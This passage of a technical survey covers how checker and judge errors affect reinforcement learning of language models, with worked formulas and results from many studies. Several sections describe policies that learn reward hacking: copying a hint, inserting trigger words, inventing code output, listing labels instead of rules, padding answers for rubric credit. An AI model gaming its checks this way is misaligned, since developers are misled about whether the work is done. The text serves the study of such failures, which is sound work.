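| A perfect checker whose verdict flips at random one time in ten | No | No | Yes |

The fixed tests have only the first property. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried. Running those tests again would give the same wrong result. Another checker they mention always accepted answers that were off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

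Formal proof checkers come closest to having all three properties, but they verify only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement misrepresents the original problem, a valid proof still earns the reward.

Unlike the tests, the randomly flipping checker can fail a flawless program. But the policy can't learn to exploit the checker's errors, because no way of writing the program makes a favorable flip more likely.

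### How errors shrink the reward

Let $r$ be the reward a perfect checker would give, 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the real checker gives. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects. Call their rates $a$ and $b$:

$$a = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r = 0), \qquad b = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r = 1)$$

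A wrong attempt then earns $a$ on average, and a correct one earns $1-b$. A single formula covers both cases:

$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = a(1-r) + (1-b)\,r = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones, then $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$. Correct attempts receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7 but is still positive, so on average the trainer reinforces correct attempts. The gap is positive whenever $a + b$ is less than 1. A checker that decides by coin toss has $a = b = 0.5$ and a gap of zero. If $a + b$ is more than 1, wrong attempts get more reward on average than correct ones.

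GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant $a$, and then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct attempt becomes:

| True success rate | Perfect checker | $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.73 | +1.18 |
| 5% | +4.36 | +1.95 |

The same error rates weaken the reward signal more on hard tasks. For example, a checker might accept 80% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts include 50 correct ones, of which the checker accepts 40, and 950 wrong ones, of which it accepts 95. About 70% of the rewarded attempts are then wrong. Training can still work, because a correct attempt is eight times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

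This derivation assumes that the errors depend only on whether an attempt is right, so the rates $a$ and $b$ stay the same however the policy changes. If the 95 wrong attempts have something in common that the policy can learn to produce, $a$ will rise during training and the calculation will no longer hold.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested the formula by flipping verdicts independently while training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned when the gap was positive, didn't learn when it was zero and got worse when it was negative, as the formula predicted. With a perfect checker, the model's final success rate was 20.8%. With a gap of 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

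The standard deviation may explain part of that difference. At a true success rate of 20%, a checker with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$ produces scores with a standard deviation of 0.37. Swapping the two rates leaves the gap at 0.3 but raises the standard deviation to 0.47, so GRPO divides the same gap by a larger number.

### Flipping test results on purpose

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems, with 16 attempts at each. In their main experiment, the software sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. It made this choice afresh each time a problem came up. They then ran the real tests on 90 other problems:

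| Chance of reversing a group | Best average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. Each row averages three to six runs, and the confidence interval at 20% extends from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.2. Errors in fewer than a third of the groups did little or no harm to training.

The formula helps to explain why. Reversing a group's results turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

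$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

which is $0.4A$ at 30%, weaker but still in the right direction. At 50% it is zero. The model still improved at 50%, probably because responses without a block of code always lost 0.25, and the software never reversed that penalty.

However, reversing whole groups adds only mild noise. If all 16 attempts are correct, they all score 1, or all score 0 after a reversal, so GRPO makes no update either way. If the software instead has a 10% chance of reversing each attempt separately, at least one of the 16 scores is reversed about 81% of the time. When exactly one is reversed, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, even though it is as good as the others. Such updates should cancel out over time, but they add a lot of noise. In the two runs where Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual attempts, the best score averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 when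 they reversed 10% of groups.

Real checkers probably fall in between, because similar attempts often trigger the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight attempts at the same problem, though part of that correlation may only reflect how hard the problem is. Real checkers also tend to repeat a mistake when the same problem comes up again, which the experiment didn't simulate.

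Some models tolerate far fewer wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for a fraction of the questions in mathematics training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, with rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

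### Cheap judges

In a September 2026 follow-up, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues used model judges instead of programs and added no noise. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions from HealthBench, and also trained the largest to answer legal and financial questions from PRBench. In each training run, one of 12 judges graded the answers against a list of criteria. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the trained models.

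The judges that agreed most with the expensive models weren't always the best to train with. GPT oss 20B agreed with the expensive models more than Grok 4.20 did, but on HealthBench the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B and 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20. It scored 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model. Averaged over the three fields, the score after training with Gemma was within 0.01 of the score with the best judge, and Gemma's grading cost 98.8% less than the expensive models' grading would have.

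This result is useful to anyone paying for a judge, but it is weaker evidence that a judge's errors are harmless. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, didn't repeat runs with controlled seeds, and had no human grades for most answers. They also didn't test whether the policy could exploit the judges. After training with one weak judge, LFM2 24B, the smallest model scored well below its untrained score. The 8-billion-parameter model also got worse when its judge was an untrained copy of itself, even though that judge agreed with the expensive models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the harder medical questions.

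### A checker that reads two digits

Another study from September 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, gave a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, a task with an obvious loophole. The prompt contains six digits and a rule for replacing each one with two others, so the answer has 12 digits. The checker reads only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint in which the last two digits are right and the first ten are wrong, so a model that copies the hint always passes with a wrong answer.

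They trained the model with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 attempts and then tested it on new problems. The results are averages over five runs:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.0% | 97.2% |
| Accepted but wrong, as a share of accepted attempts | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Before GRPO, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, some of which copied the hint, so it started GRPO already exploiting the checker. At that point, 39% of its attempts gave a wrong answer that the checker accepted, and these made up 56.2% of all accepted attempts. The experiment therefore shows how quickly GRPO can spread an existing exploit, not that a model would discover one by itself.

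The error formula would not have predicted this problem at the start of training. This checker never rejects a correct answer, so $b = 0$. It initially accepted 39.0 of every 69.5 wrong answers, so $a$ was 0.56 and the gap was 0.44. Qwen models learned well with a gap that size in the experiments with random errors. Here, the policy learned to make the one kind of mistake that the checker accepts, which raised $a$ to 0.99 and almost eliminated the gap.

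Copied hints and correct answers both earn 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Copying won anyway, and a simplified model that Moya and colleagues analyse suggests why. Suppose there are only three possible responses: a correct one, an exploit and one that the checker rejects. Let $p_G$ be the probability of the correct response and $p_H$ that of the exploit. If training follows the reward exactly and each response has its own adjustable weight, then

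$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1 - p_G - p_H)(p_H - p_G)$$

The more common of the two accepted responses is sampled and reinforced more often, so it becomes even more common relative to the other. In the experiment, copying started out more common, with $p_H$ at 0.39 and $p_G$ at 0.305.

A real network uses the same weights to produce every response, so reinforcing correct answers can also raise or lower the probability of the exploit. An exploit that starts out rarer than correct answers can therefore end up more common. Moya and colleagues ran small simulations in which the checker accepted two-thirds of responses at the start. When 10% of the accepted responses were exploits, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

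They also proved that nobody can detect this kind of failure from the training record alone, because the rewards would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Someone has to check some of the answers another way. Using such checks on a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training brought correctness to 95.2%.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Two checkers can start with the same error rate but affect training differently. Suppose the shop's comparison fails at random and accepts one wrong exchange in ten. Any wrong exchange then earns 0.1 on average, whatever the mistake. Now suppose the comparison works but ignores the payment method, and one wrong exchange in ten is wrong only because the assistant charged the wrong card. The false positive rate is still 10%, but an exchange whose only mistake is the wrong card now earns 1 every time, so the trainer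 reinforces it as strongly as a correct one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. Then they added one fault at a time to the checker:

| Fault | What the policy learned | Effect on true accuracy |
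|---|---|---|
| Reverse some verdicts at random | Nothing in particular | Slower progress, mostly to a similar level |
| Reject correct answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Slower progress to a similar level |
| Reject correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese (Qwen) or to confuse the language detector with repeated words (OLMo) | Much slower progress |
| Accept answers that are close enough | To give approximate answers | Stalled |
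| Accept anything containing "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly" and then mostly do the sum properly | Stalled |
| Accept anything containing "python" | To write Python-like code and make up its output | Collapsed |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the trigger word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". They also report that the policy didn't exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. A deterministic fault can therefore be more dangerous than an erratic one, because it rewards the exploit every time.

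The table also shows why false negatives tend to do less harm than false positives. A policy that learns to avoid false negatives still has to get the sum right, but one that learns to trigger false positives doesn't.

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the responses containing a trigger $t$ really were:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

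$S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from a perfect checker. If a trigger is common from the start and $C(t)$ is negative, training collapses. If $C(t)$ is positive, training tends to stall because nearly every response soon earns a reward and the scores in each group are equal. Rare triggers with a negative $C(t)$ usually disappear.

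Reducing the checker's error rate can make the policy worse. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policy ended up less accurate. One-sided errors seem to push the policy consistently too high or too low, whereas errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the accepted range.

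### Does this resolve the conflict?

Egashira and colleagues' rule mostly explains these results. It predicts the collapse that Moya and colleagues saw, because copying the hint was common from the start and always wrong. The reversed test results followed no pattern that the policy could learn, so they only weakened the signal. The error rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Qwen3 8B learned well with a checker that was wrong 30% of the time, and Qwen2-0.5B collapsed with one that was initially wrong 39% of the time, but the trigger word "python" caused a collapse even though the checker's error rate started out very low.

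The study of cheap judges fits this distinction less neatly, because most of the judges trained good models even though judges' errors aren't random. An exploitable fault does no harm until the policy learns to use it. In an example with programs from Gupta and Joshi, MBPP's incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed and the false positives didn't spread during 800 steps of training.

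Sometimes a policy finds the fault in a checker without help. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the model had to infer a rule from labelled examples, but the checker only tested whether its answer labelled those examples correctly. After training, one model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard problems. From about step 250, the measured reward kept rising while the true reward levelled off.

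A developer can't easily predict which of these will happen. Measuring the error rate before training gives a rough idea of how much random errors will hurt training, but little information about exploits. A developer can learn more by continuing to measure $a$ during training, using a second, better check on the policy's own attempts. If $a$ rises along with the reward, the policy is probably learning to exploit the checker's mistakes.

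### Random rewards that raised scores

A coin toss has a gap of zero, so by the formula it should teach nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
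| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the gain from real ones. The result didn't carry over well to other models at the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and much of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before clipping stops the update. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to pass 1.08 to be clipped, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping makes the model more likely to do what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B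 tends to reason by writing code, which seems to help it with these problems.

Later work has offered other explanations for the gains. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another explanation from the same paper is that the model's starting score was probably too low because of a mismatch in how the evaluation presented the questions, so part of the gain may have come from learning the expected format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern after comparing the starting scores in several papers, including this one, with official results.

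*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's responses are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards can make an ability that the model already has easier to use. It also found effects in OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so they aren't unique to Qwen. These explanations can all be partly true. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

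A rising benchmark score doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything about the task. Many studies of verifier errors use Qwen models (44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review), so some of the tolerance to errors they report may come from the model rather than the method. A developer can test for this by training the same model with random rewards and using problems published after the model was released. Of the 29.1 points Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained with correct rewards, only 7.7 can clearly be attributed to those rewards after subtracting the gain from random ones.

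## Rewards from learned models and model judges

A program can't check some qualities, such as how clearly the shop assistant explained a price difference, so a reward model or a model judge has to score them. These models tend to make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

It is usually easier to say which of two explanations is better than to give each one a mark, so reward models learn from pairs. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the standard design. A developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, the score. Let $r_c$ be the score of the answer that a person chose and $r_r$ the score of the answer they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, gives that choice the probability

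$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

and training minimizes the loss $-\log P$. Suppose a customer prefers one explanation of the chair's price to another. The loss depends on how the reward model scored the two:

| Score of the preferred explanation | Score of the other | $P$ | Loss | Size of the correction, $1-P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
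| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |

Each update raises the preferred explanation's score and lowers the other's. The update is largest when the model scores the other explanation higher.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but a developer can't decide that everything above 1 is good enough. The loss also doesn't depend on why the customer preferred an explanation. If customers mostly chose the longer one, the model could reduce its loss by giving longer explanations higher scores.

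Other reward models learn from correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model learns to predict, at each token, whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct, so it can score every step.

### Optimizing too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains on a learned score for too long. Human grading would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human opinion. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. The policy then trained on a small model's score, while the large model's score showed whether the answers were really improving.

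The learned score kept rising. The reference score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the reference score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the policy's probabilities from where they started. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how useful the learned score is at first, and $\beta$ how quickly its errors take over. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the reference score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4, and is back to zero when the divergence reaches 55.

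Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the reference score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A penalty for drifting from the original policy had the same effect as stopping early and never produced a better reference score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

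Random error alone doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers whose learned score is 2 points higher then raises true quality by 1 point on average, so the noise halves the gain but doesn't reverse it. A fall requires a different kind of noise, or errors that the policy can learn to exploit, like the trigger words in the experiments with faulty program checks.

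Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their reference is a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

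where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. This form explained 97–99% of the variation in their measurements. They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K,\ \log(1+2pM))}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true quality of answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $pM$ is 1,000 and the divergence is unrestricted, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises the limit to 4.5, an increase of only 14%.

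The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by picking the best of many answers and by reweighting the original policy's answers, so it may not hold exactly for GRPO.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

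Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that an accurate reward model can still train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's own answers nearly equal scores. Consider two reward models scoring four explanations of the chair's price:

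| Explanation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Second best | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Third best | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| Worst | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| **Variance of the scores** | 0.000125 | 0.085 |

Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Model B's variance is 680 times model A's, so the bound is about nine times as high for model A, even though A is more accurate.

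They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. This is possible because accuracy is measured on pairs of answers the policy may never write, while training depends on the answers it does write. For the same reason, a reward model can work well for one policy and provide almost no signal for another.

The proof applies to the plain average reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the best explanation gets almost the same advantage with model A (+1.34) as with model B (+1.37). The small spread of model A's scores then causes a different problem, because minor errors can change the ranking. An error of 0.03 would raise model A's score for the worst explanation to match its score for the best, while the same error in model B's scores would leave the worst explanation last.

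Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold in experiments with GRPO and models of up to 8 billion parameters. A learned score with a larger variance sometimes produced a better policy than the true reward did. Differences in variance may also partly explain why, in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the judges that agreed most with expensive models weren't always the best to train with.

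Developers can measure the variance before training by having the policy answer some of the prompts several times and scoring the answers. They should first put the scores from different reward models on a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

### Adding up criteria

A model judge can give an answer a single mark out of ten, but the mark doesn't reveal what was wrong with the answer. A criteria list breaks the judgement into questions written for one prompt. For each criterion $j$, the judge returns $c_j = 1$ if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights $w_j$, the reward is

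$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example in which a 65 kg patient has dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that full correction would take 780 units, but recommends about 150 at first because correcting too quickly is risky. Three of the seven criteria, with the weights used for their categories in training, are

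- applies the right formula to calculate the requirement (1.0);
- recommends about 150 units over the first four hours (1.0);
- explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (0.7).

Four answers to the question might score as follows:

| Answer | Formula | Dose | Explanation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three criteria | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 / 2.7 = 1 | +1.39 |
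| Calculates 780 and recommends 150 without explaining why | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 / 2.7 = 0.74 | +0.25 |
| Recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63 | −0.25 |
| Calculates 780 and recommends all of it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 / 2.7 = 0.37 | −1.39 |

The last answer recommends more than five times the reference dose but still earns 0.37 for its arithmetic. If every other answer in the group scored lower, GRPO would reinforce this one.

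### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues built lists like this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and o3-mini the science criteria, working from reference answers. The lists averaged 7.5 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared five ways of scoring an answer:

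- The judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 without any criteria.
- The judge gives a mark after comparing the answer with a reference answer.
- The judge checks four general criteria, such as concision, that are the same for every question.
- The judge checks each of the question's own criteria, and a program adds up the weights.
- The judge reads the question's criteria and gives one overall mark.

The overall mark based on question-specific criteria worked best. Compared with marks given without criteria, it produced relative score gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It was only slightly better than marks based on a reference answer. The four general criteria did worse because they did not cover what each question required.

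In a second experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark without criteria | 23.9% |
| Mark based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a criteria list alone adds about eight points, and using both adds 12. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest criteria-based method significantly outperformed scoring against a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points.

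Weighting the criteria as essential, important or optional doesn't seem to have helped. The score was 37.2% with the full lists and 38.8% without those labels. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so having more criteria probably helped.

Removing the "pitfalls", which describe common mistakes, made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't easily predict which mistakes matter. Confusing wording may also have contributed. They say that meeting a pitfall criterion should add to the score, as with "avoids misinformation". But the pitfall for the bicarbonate question begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that took it literally would reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

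Criteria helped most when the judge was small. The trained policy scored 26.7% with criteria and 22.0% without them when the judge had 7 billion parameters, but the gap was only 0.1 points when the judge had 14 billion.

The main weakness of the HealthBench comparison is that GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. Some of the 31% gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but harder to explain this way, because those questions have an answer key.

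### Rising scores and worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judging its answers against lists of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

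With GPT-4o-mini, the judge's score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 updates for criteria that the judge had started to credit since the last check. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
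| New credits rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Best HealthBench score, medical | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.316 at the last checkpoint |

Between steps 200 and 450, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain, though its training score showed no sign of the decline. Before training, only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts wrongly credited an answer. The share was far higher among credits newly gained during training, because training had just changed those verdicts.

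Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for instance by giving one of two required facts. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

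A stronger judge therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without a panel. They have the policy write ten answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. As training succeeds, the policy increasingly writes as if it had seen the criteria, so the gap between the two probabilities shrinks. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

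This evidence is limited because each setting had one training run and the panel's models could miss the same flaws as the judges. But the decline on HealthBench supports the panel's verdict.

### Rewarding mentions

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the list leaves something out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the criteria in view, the panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it favoured the original on 78.4%. Ratings without criteria, on a scale of 1 to 7, changed as follows:

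| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The criteria probably explain much of this. About 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify that a claim was true or check that something was absent. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer, made more factual claims and got more of them wrong.

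A shop assistant could exploit such a list by mentioning the price difference, the returns policy, the delivery time and the chair's history in every message. A criterion against irrelevant detail would help, but no list can cover every way to write a bad message.

HealthBench scores rose until the end of this run, so they didn't show the decline. But 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's criteria rewards content, so the scores would not reflect some of the same faults.

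Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to correctness, adding criteria for specific faults, and updating the lists of criteria during training, but they didn't test these ideas. A simpler safeguard is to have people or models regularly compare some answers without using the criteria.

### Giving criteria to a program where possible

A program can check some criteria without relying on a judge's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model copies the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The same model judges the remaining criteria directly.

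The model that copies the value never sees the correct one, because otherwise it might report the correct value even if the answer didn't contain it. It also can't see the image, from which it could work out the answer itself. Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on ordinary answers and on answers that should have failed:

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrongly credited: no final answer | Wrongly credited: written to fool the scorer |
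|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Scorer sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

A test on ordinary answers would have shown almost no difference between the three versions. The precautions matter only for strange answers, but a policy may learn to write those if they score well. Even the full method gave credit to 18% of the answers written to fool it, so a policy could still learn to exploit it.

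Yu and colleagues also give a reward of zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. If the dose were an essential criterion in the bicarbonate example, the recommendation of 780 units would earn 0 instead of 0.37.

Averaged over 15 image benchmarks, the complete method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on the final answer alone, depending on the dataset. Yu and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose each run's best checkpoint, so both methods' absolute scores are probably somewhat inflated.

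### Criteria that everyone meets

As a policy improves, more of its answers meet the same criteria, and those criteria stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Suppose every answer to the bicarbonate question now has the right formula and dose, but only half explain the partial correction. The rewards are 1 and 0.74, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. The explanation criterion alone then determines the update, however small its weight. In the same way, a trivial formatting criterion could dominate training once the policy meets all the others.

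Yu and colleagues remove easy questions before training. They keep a question only if at least one of the original model's eight answers gets no credit on an essential criterion. In one dataset, this left 9,551 of 38,870 questions. The model averaged 0.82 on the full dataset and 0.42 on the remaining questions.

They also spread out scores that are close together. If three answers to a text-reading task score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92 on a criterion, all above the pass mark, the software changes these to 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The differences then affect the total more, but so does any noise in the original scores. An answer gets zero if its adjusted scores on two essential criteria are below 1, so an answer that originally scored 0.97 on both could get zero if other answers did slightly better. If every answer simply meets a criterion, there is no difference to spread out.

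Better criteria can help a judge distinguish between attempts. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had GPT-5 solve each mathematics problem several times and then compare its correct and incorrect solutions. The resulting criteria describe the differences, so they are likely to distinguish between attempts at first. But they reflect GPT-5's mistakes rather than the policy's, and they are not updated as the policy changes.

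### Criteria for individual steps

Judges can also reward the appearance of careful work. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the *Rubrics as Rewards* method, the average number of self-correcting phrases in its solutions to 2025 AIME problems rose from 0.9 to 25.4. They classified 48.1% of the solutions as stuck in a loop, and 24.2% of those were correct, compared with 53.4% of the rest. The untrained model looped more often (56.8%), so training taught the model to display self-correction without making repetition in general more common.

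A single score for a whole solution also gives many steps the wrong reward. In 1,000 solutions by the original model, 18.2% of the steps in correct solutions were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in incorrect solutions were right. Xie and colleagues therefore have the judge link each criterion to a numbered step. The trainer adds up the criterion scores for each step, compares the total with those for the same step in other attempts, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the final answer.

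Suppose two of four attempts reach the right answer, so their outcome advantages are +1 and those of the other two are −1. At step 2, three attempts score 0.2 and one scores −0.3 because it contains an arithmetic error:

| Step 2 | Outcome | Step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
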